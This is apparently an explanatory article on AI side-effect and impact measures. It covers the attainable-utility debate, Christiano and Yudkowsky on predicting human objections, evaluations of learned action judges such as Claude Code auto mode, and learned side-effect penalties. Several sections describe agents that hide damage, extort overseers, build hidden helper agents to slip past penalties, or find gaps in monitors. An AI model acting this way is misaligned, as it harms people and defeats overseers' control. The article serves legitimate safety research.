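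Shah also pointed out that the approval incentive could paralyse the agent. This would happen if overseers fully accepted the paperclip device that sets the ImpactUnit, but every other action made them very slightly more likely to switch the agent off. Turner had already noticed this problem. Almost any action has long-term consequences that shift the chance of shutdown a little, if only through noise in the agent's predictions. The ImpactUnit measures the immediate impact of making a paperclip, so the allowance doesn't account for this noise.

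With the previous section's numbers, an agent with an attainable utility of 0.8 incurs a penalty of 0.0008 when an action shifts the chance of shutdown by a tenth of a percentage point. The noise from 125 such actions uses up an allowance of 0.1, and the noise from just one uses four-fifths of the stricter allowance of 0.001. Shifts in opposite directions don't cancel out, because the formula adds the absolute value of each change.

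Turner was unsure whether this was a flaw. He suggested that the more people approve of a harmless action, the closer its average effect on the chance of shutdown will be to zero, so the noise might steer the agent towards actions that people like. But he added that "this could be too restrictive". The formula also penalizes actions that make shutdown less likely, so the agent gains nothing from impressing sceptical overseers, which weakens his first suggestion.

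In a later comment, Turner tentatively reported that he had reformulated the long-term penalty so that the total no longer depended on how finely one divided the agent's actions. He believed this also removed the approval noise. Any such repair has to be selective, because the approval incentive, like the noise, works by shifting the chance of shutdown, and a formula that ignored all such shifts would remove both.

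Turner's rule against raising the ImpactUnit may cause a similar paralysis. Shah expected the rule to eliminate about half of all actions by default, which is a serious problem for an agent that acts in many small steps. Turner called this "a great point" but did not propose a fix in that exchange.

### Benefits that approval cannot license

An AUP agent can be barred from doing what people want even when it predicts their wishes perfectly. Shah imagined an asteroid about to wipe out humanity. The agent correctly predicts that people would want it to stop the asteroid, but the penalty still rules that out. If the impact would also destroy the agent, its attainable utility is zero after doing nothing and 0.8 after deflecting the asteroid, a difference eight times an allowance of 0.1. Approval works here only as a veto, because the formula can add a penalty to plans that people would punish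 but can't offset the penalty on plans they would be grateful for.

Shah's second example was a fleet of von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find. If people wanted such probes but couldn't build them alone, an AUP agent couldn't do it for them. Turner thought there was a way, but he had not yet published his reasoning and didn't give it in the exchange. He was more willing to concede the asteroid example. He told another critic that saving humanity from natural disasters is a high-impact job, and that a low-impact agent would be more useful as a technical adviser, helping people design something better suited to that job.

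Designing an elder-care robot is a much more ordinary request. Shah tentatively claimed that AUP either can't do this within its budget or, with a large enough budget, would also carry out a catastrophic plan for some other goal. He reasoned that a good design might contain ideas people could use to build a dangerous general AI, so its effects might be large and hard to predict. Turner didn't dispute the example. He replied that he had never claimed AUP was safe for a general AI, and that the agent's assigned goal should point very roughly in the right direction anyway. Shah agreed that such a goal would help.

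Turner's more general reply was that designers can raise the budget, N, gradually. If a goal requires a large impact, they can stop when the agent first finds a plan that achieves it. That plan should have only the impact it needs, without the extra damage a bigger budget would permit. Daniel Filan, who later started AXRP, found this convincing only to the extent that he accepted AUP's idea of impact. AUP gave high scores to some things he considered harmless, so the plan with the smallest impact by Turner's measure might not be the one people would mind least.

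A larger allowance gives the agent room for ambitious work, but it also makes the threat of shutdown less reliable at keeping out bad plans. In the worked example, a plan that is sure to get the agent shut down lowers its attainable utility by 0.8, however angry its overseers are. That loss rules the plan out if the allowance is 0.1, but only subtracts 0.8 from the plan's score if the allowance is 1. The agent will then accept shutdown if the plan adds more than 0.8 to its task score.

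### Warning of a disaster and causing one

Filan extended the problem to an agent whose job is to warn people about natural disasters. Suppose people will prevent a disaster if the agent warns them, but not otherwise. The warning then changes the future as much as the disaster would. Filan concluded that AUP allows the agent to give the warning only if it also allows the agent to cause such a disaster.

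Suppose an earthquake would cut the agent's attainable utility from 0.8 to 0.5, and a warning would let people protect everything the agent depends on. Giving the warning raises attainable utility from 0.5 to 0.8, so the penalty is 0.3. Triggering an earthquake that would not otherwise have happened lowers it from 0.8 to 0.5, so the penalty is again 0.3. Because the penalties are equal, no single allowance can permit the warning and rule out triggering the earthquake.

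Turner replied that approval breaks the symmetry, because people would shut down an agent that caused an earthquake but not one that warned them about an earthquake. If people were certain to find out, an agent that caused the earthquake would lose its whole attainable utility of 0.8, twice the larger allowance. Turner noted that this works only if people switch the agent off when it causes a disaster and leave it running when it fails to prevent one.

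Filan answered that AUP responds to whether people will actually object, and not to whether they would object if they were fully informed. An agent might cause a disaster without anyone tracing it back. In the earthquake example, with a chance q that people discover the cause and shut the agent down, the penalty is

0.8 − 0.5 × (1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.5q

An allowance of 0.4 therefore rules out the earthquake only if the chance of discovery is above 20%. Turner's reply refutes the strict equivalence, but only for disasters that people have a fair chance of tracing to the agent. He had a rough intuition that the approval incentive would be strong enough even if the agent was fairly likely to avoid discovery. Filan pointed out that available tools revealed very little about the reasoning of most machine learning systems, and he didn't want to assume that this would change. Turner thought that many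 kinds of agent would have a reason to make themselves hard to inspect.

Turner also argued that an agent rewarded for saving people from disasters gains nothing by causing them, unless it would also earn credit for the rescue. Filan didn't accept this as a defence. An impact measure is meant to stop the agent when something crazy turns out to be an unexpectedly good way to achieve its goal, so the designers can't assume that no such incentive exists.

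They also disagreed about what the agent should do after a mistake. AUP gives it little reason to repair large changes, because the comparison with doing nothing restarts from the damaged world. Turner preferred this. If the agent had failed to foresee that people would object, he saw no reason to trust its model with the repairs, and people could shut it down and clean up. Filan agreed where people had already moved to shut it down, but he argued that people might take a long time to understand what had happened, and that some damage comes from events the agent predicted correctly. He imagined an earthquake along the San Andreas fault that disrupts the work of the engineers who supervise the agent.

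### Extortion and the appeal to what people would do

In the comments on Turner's earlier list of requirements, someone asked whether an AI system might extort people by causing or threatening extreme suffering. This could require less physical change than the ordinary work of achieving its goal. Turner answered that AUP measures changes in what the agent could achieve, not how different the world looks, so extortion that gives the agent more power incurs a penalty. He added that the agent would have to reveal itself to its victims, who would then want to shut it down.

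The commenter suggested that the agent could get around this by extorting people who have no control over its off-switch and forcing them to keep quiet, or by extorting its overseers and making them promise not to use the switch. Turner replied to the second suggestion that AUP evaluates a threat by what would happen if the agent did nothing after making it. In that scenario, the overseers can see that the agent isn't following up, so they can shut it down.

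Turner called this a "counterfactual approval incentive", but the counterfactual changes only what the agent does next. It concerns how people would react if the agent stopped acting, and gives them no extra information. If the agent secretly threatened a third party, the overseers would still not know about it. The reply also doesn't cover a threat that a separate machine would carry out automatically, since that threat keeps its force after the agent stops. The agent would incur a penalty for building the machine, but the size of the penalty depends on how much the machine changes what the agent could achieve.

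Turner declined to say that AUP would prevent every such case. He regarded protection against temporary harms as a bonus, while the commenter thought that avoiding them was the main purpose of an impact measure. Nearly everyone would consider extortion an unacceptable side effect even if its victims eventually recovered, but a measure built to preserve people's future options may allow it. A contributor to the 2019 discussion distinguished methods safe for general use from methods safe enough for reducing threats to humanity's survival, where lesser harms may be worth the risk.

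### Whether intent verification can help

Several of Turner's replies depend on intent verification, his check that each action serves the assigned goal. To show why AUP might need such a check, Stuart Armstrong imagined an agent that releases a second agent, which kills everyone and replaces them with robots that behave as the people would have. The future might look much the same to the first agent as it would have otherwise, so AUP might not penalize the killings. Turner expected intent verification to block this, because releasing the second agent would help the first avoid the penalty rather than achieve its goal.

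Armstrong doubted that the check could distinguish this trick from genuine restraint. His example was a coffee-making robot that walks around a baby, which also gives up a little speed for something other than coffee. Turner replied that the check compares each action with doing nothing, not with the best possible plan, so a slow route to the coffee still passes. He added that crushing the baby might get the robot shut down before it made any coffee. Avoiding the baby therefore helps the robot make coffee, but only if somebody would react to the crushing.

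Armstrong's next example was a machine that asks how many paperclips to make and then asks the user to confirm that they don't want any more. An agent that orders one paperclip and confirms shows the restraint its designers want. But the confirmation, judged on its own, makes paperclips harder to obtain than leaving the question open would, so a check that looks at small enough steps can forbid restraint. Turner proposed a looser check for larger actions, in which the agent follows the best plan for its goal until the impact becomes too high, but he left open how far either check could be relaxed.

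Another commenter found that the check can make the agent wait. If the agent's world is perfectly predictable and its plan would work equally well at any time, taking the first step now helps the goal no more than waiting would, so the check forbids that step until the last moment at which the plan can still succeed. In a hundred-year epoch, the agent might do nothing for nearly a century. Turner agreed, but thought such worlds would be uncommon.

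The check can also be too loose. One commenter described a hidden helper agent that contributes slightly to the assigned goal, which might be enough to pass. Turner hoped that breaking the helper's construction into smaller steps would expose some that didn't serve the goal, but he acknowledged such steps might not always exist. The commenter then described a successor agent that limits its own impact just enough for the first agent to be allowed to build it. Turner suggested that approval incentives might deter the first agent from building it. Neither safeguard reliably stops a plan that serves the goal and goes unnoticed, as the covered camera case showed.

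### How Turner's view changed

Turner listed further doubts in 2019 in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*. Low-impact agents might be much harder to put to useful work, which was close to Shah's original complaint. Turner also expected competition to encourage people to cut corners on safety measures that take computing power or time, including the time needed to start with a small impact budget and raise it slowly.

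By 2021, when he appeared on AXRP, he was less excited about using impact measures to make a powerful general AI safe. He compared the budget to a knob that companies would feel pressure to turn up a little further than their rivals, even if the measure worked. With many companies deciding independently, he expected someone to turn it too far. He also said the approach does not address inner alignment, the problem of making a trained system pursue the objective its designers chose. He still saw a practical use for impact measures in stopping robots from breaking things.

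In a review of his 2018 post, Turner restated the case for AUP without making approval central. He presented it mainly as a penalty on an agent for becoming more able to achieve its own goal, and such a penalty requires no knowledge of human values. This version avoids Shah's objection that AUP is really a form of value learning, but it loses most of what approval was supposed to add, because an agent that doesn't seek power may still cause unacceptable side effects, such as spilling the bathwater.

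On AXRP, Filan described a case in which AUP discourages the agent from closing an open door, and the wind then blows in and breaks a vase. Turner said that people's reactions were a big part of his reason for restarting the comparison at each step. If the agent did something people disliked, they would respond, and the penalty would take their response into account. But the formula treats a person who comes to correct the agent the same as the wind. Turner did not yet know how to account for people's corrections without discouraging the agent from preventing damage like the broken vase.

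## Predicting which changes people would object to

AUP accounts for disapproval only if people are likely to notice a change and switch the agent off. In the comments under Arbital's entry on low impact, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested that an agent could instead predict what people would say if asked. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who created the entry, replied at length.

The entry's alternative to low impact was a complete list of bad effects, which Christiano thought was a straw man. An agent doesn't need such a list if it can generalize from a limited number of human judgements.

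### Predicting the answer to a question

In Christiano's version, the agent's model of the world contains variables, such as whether a vase is whole or how much water is in a bucket. Before acting, the agent works out which variables its plan would change. For each one, it estimates the chance that a person, if asked, would say "changing that variable is problematic." If the chance is too high, it avoids changing that variable. The agent doesn't have to ask anyone at the time, as long as it has enough information about people to predict the answer.

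A good predictor would handle many of the cases where a penalty on the size of side effects fails. It would flag the late husband's bathwater but not an ordinary bucket of water. It would let the homeless family move into their new house and the chemical plant capture carbon dioxide. The agent would gain nothing by hiding damage, because the prediction is about whether people would object to the damage itself, whether or not they find out. But AUP measures side effects with a formula, while this approach has to predict people's objections, which depend on their values.

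### From big changes to important ones

Christiano argued that even a poor predictor could do as well as an impact measure. Suppose an agent can't learn which changes are important to people, but can learn to recognise big ones. It can still learn roughly how often big changes are important. If 1% of them are, it can give every big change a 1% chance of being important. A reasonable learner that can recognise big changes should predict at least as well as this rule.

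Suppose a plan brings a benefit of 5 points but involves a big change that has a 1% chance of being important to people. If an important change means a loss of 1,000 points, the expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and the plan's expected value is 5 − 10 = −5. Dropping the plan is better, since that has a value of zero.

If the agent can ask someone first, with 2 points deducted for asking, it can do better still. In 99% of cases the person has no objection and the agent gets the 5-point benefit, so asking is worth 0.99 × 5 − 2 = 2.95 points. Asking is better than dropping the plan whenever the deduction is less than 4.95 points, which is almost the whole benefit.

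An agent that follows this rule avoids big changes or asks about them, just as it would with an explicit impact measure. Learning more about people can only help. For example, the agent might discover that nine-tenths of big changes have a 0.1% chance of being important and the other tenth have a 9.1% chance, which leaves the average at 1%. In the safer group, the expected loss is 1, so the agent can go ahead without asking and gain 4. In the riskier group, it should still ask, which is worth about 2.5. Its average gain rises from 2.95 to about 3.85 per plan.

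All this assumes that the agent's estimates hold for the plans it considers. The 1% is an average over past cases, and a more capable agent may come up with plans unlike any of them.

### Odd cases and the planner that finds them

Yudkowsky replied that he was worried that teaching an agent what to avoid would fail, and that he had not been assuming a fixed list. He compared the danger to a neural network that may do well on ordinary pictures but can be fooled by the right pattern of static. Nobody knows about the failure until someone shows the network that pattern. Similarly, an agent might learn a peculiar version of "objectionable" that matches people's judgements on every labelled example but goes wrong when the agent gains new options.

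A planner makes such errors more dangerous because it searches for plans that score well. Suppose an agent is choosing among 10,000 plans, and its predictor is right about all but one of them, an accuracy of 99.99%. The remaining plan would do 1,000 points of harm to people, but the predictor doesn't flag it. If the agent picked a plan at random, the expected harm from this error would be only 0.1 points. But avoiding objectionable changes usually takes some effort, and the unflagged plan saves that effort. If this gives it the highest score, the agent chooses it every time and does the full 1,000 points of harm.

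Yudkowsky wanted to find an understandable core to low impact, if one exists, because designers who know which rule an agent has learned can work out how it will apply to new options. If they have only trained the agent on examples, they have to hope that it generalises correctly.

Yudkowsky was also thinking about systems of limited intelligence. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) discusses systems that carry out short-term goals chosen by their users, without open-ended strategic planning. In his reply to Christiano, Yudkowsky expected developers to avoid making such a system so intelligent that they could assume it would learn everything it needed to. They would then have more reason to build in a concept of low impact than to rely on the system to work out what people would object to.

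Christiano anticipated part of this. He considered a shift from a weak agent with dumb plans to a smarter agent whose cleverer plans might also be better at appearing to have little impact. He also considered that a predictor might ignore "big change" and rely on another clue that works better in simple environments but generalises worse. His argument shows that a good strategy is available to a learner, but a learner trained in simple environments may settle on a different one.

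### When people can't check everything

Christiano's original comment also covered agents that predict badly. Such an agent would have many variables that people might object to it changing. He argued that it could still behave well if it responded appropriately to its uncertainty, by leaving those variables alone or asking about them.

Yudkowsky answered that people can check only a limited number of actions. He imagined a team of ten checkers who could together do 40 detailed checks and 400 quick ones a day without getting sloppy. If the agent notices a catastrophic action but ranks it 1,000th on its list of possible catastrophes, nobody will reach it that day. Yudkowsky thought the action would then go ahead unchecked if the agent was allowed to do anything at all.

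At Christiano's 1%, about 10 of 1,000 big changes will be important, and how many of those the team finds depends heavily on the agent's ranking. If the agent can't tell which changes are important, and the team gives every item a single check, quick or detailed, the team will reach 440 and find at best four or five of the important ones. The agent can safely refuse to make the other 560 until someone has checked them, but about 554 of those would have been harmless.

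Yudkowsky's example assumes that unchecked actions go ahead. Christiano's rule would stop many of them, since a 1% chance of losing 1,000 points outweighs a benefit of 5. If a catastrophe would mean losing a million points, a benefit of 5 justifies the plan only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 200,000. An agent that can't estimate such small chances reliably will have to flag nearly everything or trust estimates that may be wrong. Yudkowsky thought that any procedure strong enough to catch the disasters would also produce a huge number of false alarms, because the agent would lack the information to tell the two apart.

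### How hard it is to predict an objection

Christiano was more optimistic because he thought the worst mistakes would be easy to avoid. On another Arbital page, he wrote that an agent needs "only the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that its user would not approve of being killed. He expected that an agent with a somewhat mistaken idea of what people want would still ask them what to do and avoid manipulating them, so they could correct its other mistakes. In his view, a wide range of initial behaviour would be good enough to lead eventually to the right behaviour.

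In the comments, Christiano described an objection from Yudkowsky that a predictor might conclude that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, and then use a slightly wrong account of what they value. If that account ranked killing the users highest, the system might predict that they would approve. Christiano replied that any person would find this prediction comically bad. He thought the real question was how hard it would be for a machine to notice that the prediction was bad, or at least uncertain. An agent that recognised its uncertainty could avoid the plan or ask.

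Ryan Carey, another commenter, thought Christiano's picture worked for an agent that samples from the actions people normally take, since actions close to good ones may also be good. But an agent that optimises could still find the rare harmful exceptions, with catastrophic results. This is the same problem as the one bad plan in 10,000, and it remains even if most objections are easy to predict.

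Christiano and Yudkowsky agree on more than their tone suggests. Christiano accepted that it is worth studying what sort of impact measure an agent might learn and how it would generalise, and he thought they might not disagree about what the finished agent would look like. But they disagree about how much people must understand before relying on it. Christiano pointed out that learning has a better track record than working things out by hand and fits more easily into existing systems, and he doubted that low impact has a clean theoretical definition. Yudkowsky thought that safety systems generalised from labelled data would almost inevitably lead to disaster if people didn't fully understand how those systems would handle edge cases.

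Christiano also thought that few situations call for a value-free measure. In a comment quoted in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, he argued that people would need one if they could build AI that would radically transform the world, had all decided not to, and were mainly worried about doing it by accident. He considered this situation coherent but quite unlikely.

Taylor and colleagues listed a research problem that could bring the two approaches closer together. They wanted to train classifiers to form "conservative concepts", which exclude highly atypical examples and edge cases. An agent with a conservative concept of an acceptable change would treat a change as objectionable unless it closely resembled ones people had already accepted. This could stop a planner from exploiting some odd cases, but it would also give Yudkowsky's checkers a longer list to review.

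### Evidence from learned judges

Researchers have not tested Christiano's proposal in the form he described, but companies and universities now use AI models to judge whether a person would accept what an AI agent is about to do. These judges provide evidence about how well AI models can predict objections. Experiments that turn people's approvals into a penalty for a planner are a separate line of research.

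Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, came closest to predicting an individual's answer. They asked 205 people which personal data an imagined assistant could share in various situations. Their model predicted each person's decisions with 85.1% accuracy, using that person's earlier answers and those of similar participants. Accuracy was 66.9% with no earlier answers from the person, and one to four earlier answers raised it by 10.8%.

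The model did better when it could leave uncertain cases undecided. Its confident predictions were 94.4% accurate, which supports Christiano's claim that an imperfect predictor can make good use of its uncertainty. But the study covered only data sharing, where mistakes are much less serious than the ones that worried Yudkowsky.

A small test in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also supports caution. A model reviewed 18 actions by an agent and could either allow each one or refer it to the user. It referred all 7 that went beyond the assigned task and 3 that the task required. But the model made the same decisions for every participant, and some users will want the agent to ask before booking an airport ride, even if the booking is part of the task.

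More evidence comes from Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic. It originally asked for approval by default before running commands or changing files, and users can still choose this. Since August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have defaulted to auto mode, which leaves many of these decisions to a second model that tries to block actions the user hasn't authorised. For example, if a user asks the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a program's code, it might delete branches on a shared server when the user meant only those on their own computer.

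Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. The judge missed 17% of them, or about nine. In a sample of 10,000 actions by the company's employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The judge first runs a quick check that errs towards blocking, then a slower one that reconsiders whatever the first flagged. The quick check alone missed only 6.6% of the bad actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, which is 850 false alarms per 10,000 harmless actions instead of 40. Yudkowsky's ten checkers could review 40 in a morning but would need almost two days for 850.

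The reason for the misses is a bigger problem for Christiano's argument. In most of the cases Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger, such as a deletion or a change to infrastructure, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat approval of one action as approval of a similar action later. Christiano expected an agent that could tell whether a change was big, but not whether it was important, to be careful with every big change. This judge recognised big changes but still allowed them on weak evidence of consent.

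Ambiguous instructions make the problem worse. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode with 128 prompts in which the user's intention was clear but the exact target, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode failed to stop 81% of the actions it should have blocked. Some of these were changes to project files, which auto mode allows without a check by the judge, so the figure overstates how badly the judge did. Ji and colleagues also deliberately chose difficult cases, so the miss rate in ordinary use should be lower.

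*OSGuard* (2026) found a similar weakness in judges of agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface. The judges labeled each action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The benchmark scores them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge misses cases or raises false alarms. The most balanced judge scored 0.85 on allowed actions, 0.80 on unrelated ones and 0.76 on unsafe ones. But on runs with added risks, no judge averaged more than 0.48 across the labels. DeAction, a judge developed for another benchmark, labeled only 58% of actions correctly in the main test. It tended not to label actions unsafe, which would be dangerous in unfamiliar cases.

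Some failures happen because the judge lacks evidence. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, gave the same model different evidence about what an agent had done. In two test environments, a judge given only the record of the agent's words and actions found 53% of the confirmed harms. Adding the findings of a second judge, which inspected the state of the environment, raised this to 94%. In a third environment, it raised the share from 67% to 77%. A single judge given both sources missed more harms than one that saw only the environment. These judges had the advantage of looking at harm already done, while a planner has to predict the state of the world before it can predict whether anyone would object to it.

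Judges can get better at catching attacks they have not seen. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a project with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted harmful actions into records of real programming work. Anthropic studied some of the attacks that had succeeded and strengthened the judge, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested the judge on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

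This is a fairly good sign that the judge had learned more than a list of known attacks. But the comparison used attacks that the old version had already faced, so it doesn't show how many new weaknesses a determined search would find in the new version. Auto mode allows a little of this searching, because the agent looks for another way to do its task after each refusal. Anthropic tells the agent to find a safer approach and not to work around the refusal. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

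## Learning a side-effect penalty from approved and rejected actions

A judge like the one in Claude Code rules on an action after the agent has chosen it. A planner can use people's verdicts earlier, by learning a penalty from them and applying it when comparing plans. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) proposed a way to do this for robots already in use. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) developed it further.

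The agent's model of the world is good enough for its task but omits details that seemed irrelevant, such as the rug that the box-pushing robot dirties. The agent asks people about some of its actions, fits a penalty that also covers actions nobody has judged, and then makes a new plan. It puts its task ahead of avoiding side effects, but it may do the task slightly worse, up to a limit called the slack, to avoid them.

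The method is for side effects that are undesirable but not dangerous and that don't stop the agent from finishing its task. They must also occur immediately, every time the agent takes a given action in a given state, so the method generally can't handle harm that builds up over several steps.

### The task first, within a slack

The agent's model is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of step-by-step decisions. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a task reward R(s, a). Saisubramanian and colleagues keep all of these unchanged and add a second function, R_N(s, a), the penalty for the side effects of action a in state s. Because the two functions are separate, what the agent learns about side effects on rugs cannot change its reward for moving boxes.

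The experiments use costs instead of rewards. Let C(π) be the expected task cost of a plan π, C* the lowest possible task cost, P(π) the expected total of the plan's side-effect penalties, and δ the slack. The agent's problem is then

minimise P(π) subject to C(π) ≤ C* + δ

If several plans have the same penalty, the agent takes the one with the lowest task cost.

In *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian gives the example of a best cost of 10 and a slack of 5, which allows any plan with a cost of up to 15. Suppose a delivery robot can drive through a flower bed (cost 10, penalty 8), along its edge (cost 13, penalty 1) or around the garden (cost 17, penalty 0). The slack rules out the route around the garden, so the robot drives along the edge, which has the lower penalty of the remaining two routes.

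People's verdicts on the robot's actions determine the penalties, but the robot's route also depends on the slack. With a slack below 3, it drives through the flowers. With a slack of at least 3 but less than 7, it takes the edge, and with 7 or more it goes around the garden. The robot may therefore still drive over the flowers after someone has told it not to, because a rejection only adds a penalty, which the robot avoids if the slack allows.

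A weight like the λ in impact measures could also make the robot choose the edge, at any value between about 0.43 and 4. But the designer would have to decide how much delay to accept to avoid damaging a flower, and a weight sets no fixed limit on the delay. At a weight of 3, the robot would accept up to 24 points of extra cost to avoid a penalty of 8. A slack does set a limit, but it doesn't account for how much penalty the extra cost removes. At a slack of 7, the robot takes a route that costs 4 points more than the edge route to remove the last point of penalty. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that people often won't want such a trade.

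The user can choose the slack, or the agent can calculate the smallest slack that avoids side effects entirely. It finds the best plan for the task, disables every action with a side effect, finds the best plan again and takes the difference in cost. For the delivery robot, the result is 17 − 10 = 7. If no plan is left, the calculation returns infinity. The user has to choose the slack in that case, or if the calculated slack is more than they will tolerate.

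Some evidence suggests that people accept the idea of a slack. Saisubramanian surveyed users recruited online about a robot vacuum cleaner that sprays water on the wall and a self-driving car that brakes harshly or drives fast through potholes, and received 183 valid responses for each. Respondents were generally willing to accept somewhat worse performance, such as a longer route, in exchange for fewer side effects. They were more positive about this trade for the car, since human drivers also take detours to avoid bumpy roads. How much people would tolerate depended on the person and on the severity of the effect, so no single slack will suit everyone.

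The problem above treats the slack as a budget for the whole plan, but the general method that Saisubramanian and colleagues adapt, published by Kyle Wray and colleagues in 2015, enforces it at every step. That method allows an action only if taking it and then acting as well as possible is at most (1 − γ)δ worse than taking the best action. The discount factor γ gives later costs less weight. If every step stays within this limit, the total discounted loss can't exceed δ. But with γ = 0.95, as in the experiments, and a slack of 5, the limit is only 0.25 per step. Applied literally, the rule would forbid the turn onto the edge route, which adds 3 points at once, even though the route fits the overall budget.

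### From verdicts to penalties

The agent randomly picks pairs of a state and an action and asks a person whether each action is acceptable in its paired state. An approved action gets a penalty of zero, and a rejected one gets a fixed penalty, k. In the experiments, k was the largest penalty in the problem. The agent trains a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the penalty from a few features of the state, such as the type of floor.

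Saisubramanian and colleagues compared approval with other ways of learning the penalty:

| Source of feedback | What happens | What the agent infers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties | A person gives the penalty for randomly chosen actions | Each action has the penalty given |
| Strict approval | A person rejects every action that has a side effect | Rejected actions have penalty k, approved ones 0 |
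| Lenient approval | A person rejects only actions with severe side effects | Rejected actions have penalty k, approved ones 0 |
| Corrections | A person watches the agent, stops it before a bad action and names a better one | All other actions in that state have penalty k; actions the person lets pass have 0 |
| Demonstrations | A person does the whole task a few times | Where the agent's plan differs from the demonstration, its action has penalty k |
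| Exploration | The agent tries random actions in a simulator | Each action has the penalty the simulator returns |

Corrections and demonstrations can make the agent too cautious. If a person walks around a table on the left and the agent had planned to go around it on the right, the agent infers that its own route does harm, even though that route may have been harmless.

### What the experiments found

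Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method in two simulated settings, each with five maps of 15 by 15 squares. In one, the agent pushes a box to a goal, and each action has a cost of 1. The penalty is 10 for pushing the box over one type of surface and 5 for another. In the other, the agent drives to a destination, and each move has a cost of 1 at high speed or 2 at low speed. The penalty for driving fast through a puddle is 5, or 10 if pedestrians are nearby and could be splashed.

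The comparison also included an agent that was given every penalty in advance, one that never learned about side effects, and one that subtracted a weighted penalty from its task reward instead of using a slack.

When the agent could avoid side effects completely, corrections required the least feedback. Strict approval and exact penalties both reduced side effects considerably after 500 questions. Lenient approval did worse because the agent never learned about the mild effects. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but more of them didn't always help, since they gave the agent no information about states the demonstrator never visited. The agent with a weighted penalty did poorly when it used learned penalties, however many questions it asked. With perfect knowledge of the penalties, it sometimes came close to the best possible result.

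Exploration worked about as well whether the agent took random actions 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. The agent mostly learned about states near its original route, but that was often sufficient. Somebody had already assigned the penalties in the simulator, however, so exploration still depends on human judgement.

In these settings, avoiding all side effects usually raised the agent's task cost by at most 15%. For example, a 20-square drive through three puddles would have a task cost of 20 at high speed and 23 if the agent slowed down for the puddles, an increase of 15%. When the researchers gave the agent between 40% and 100% of the slack it needed, penalties tended to fall as the slack grew, while the task cost changed very little.

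Strict approval did worse when the agent could not avoid every side effect. For example, the agent might have to push its box over either three squares of a more delicate surface, with a true total penalty of 30, or four squares of a less delicate one, with a true total penalty of 20. A strict approver rejects both effects, so each square gets the same penalty of 10. The agent then calculates a penalty of 30 for the more delicate surface and 40 for the other, and takes the more harmful route. A lenient approver would reject only the severe effect, so the agent would take the less harmful route. When some harm is unavoidable, the approver has to use a yes or no to separate bad effects from worse ones, rather than from harmless ones as in the easier cases.

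If the rug covers the whole floor, no feedback will help the agent avoid it. For such cases, Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest that people change the surroundings, for example by removing the rug before the agent starts.

The method also depends on what the agent can perceive. When the researchers removed the surface type from the agent's description of the world, the agent knew only whether it was pushing a box. It performed worse because it received approval for pushing in one place and rejection in another, and couldn't tell the two apart. An agent in the late husband's house would have the same difficulty if its description of a bucket did not include where the water came from. If a person rejected spilling that particular bucket, the penalty would also apply to spilling any other bucket that looked the same to the agent.

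These experiments are only a mild test of whether a learned penalty extends to new situations. In the box-pushing setting, the penalty depends on whether the agent is pushing the box and which of three surfaces it is on, so there are six combinations. An "unseen" state is usually a familiar combination in a different place. The results support the claim that an agent can learn a simple rule from examples and apply it across a map. They do little to settle the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky, which concerns plans unlike any that people have judged.

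### What the simulated approvers assume

In these experiments, a program rather than a person answered the agent's questions. It followed penalties that the researchers had written, so the strict approver rejected every action with a side effect, without error or inconsistency. The simulated approver also had access to the consequences of any action in any state, even one that the agent had picked at random.

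Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that people often can't give feedback on randomly chosen situations, because an isolated action reveals little about what the agent is doing overall. Corrections come with more context, but someone has to watch the agent the whole time.

The number of questions is also a problem. At five seconds per answer, 500 questions take about 42 minutes, and the 7,000 used in some of the tests would take almost ten hours. That might be acceptable for a fleet of robots that share what they learn, but few people would do it for a single household robot.

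### Choosing where to ask and in what form

An agent can ask fewer questions if it chooses them well. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) designed a method that chooses both the states to ask about and the form of the question. In a 2026 paper with the same title, Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues refined the method and tested it with people.

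The agent first groups states with similar features and asks about some states in each group. It then compares the answers with its earlier predictions and asks more questions in groups where it was wrong. The difference for a state is

D = Σ p(l) × log(p(l) ÷ q(l))

where l is one of three labels (no side effect, mild or severe), p(l) is that label's share of the state's actions according to the feedback, and q(l) is the share the agent had predicted. Suppose the agent expected three harmless actions and one severe one, but the feedback gives two of each. With natural logarithms, D = 0.5 × log(0.5 ÷ 0.75) + 0.5 × log(0.5 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.14. If the shares match, D is zero. This measure has a gap, because it compares only the shares. An agent that expects harm from the wrong action, but gets the number of harmful actions right, also scores zero.

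To choose the form of the question, the agent gives each format f a score:

score(f) = ψ(f) ÷ (V(f) × C(f)) + √(log t ÷ (n(f) + ε))

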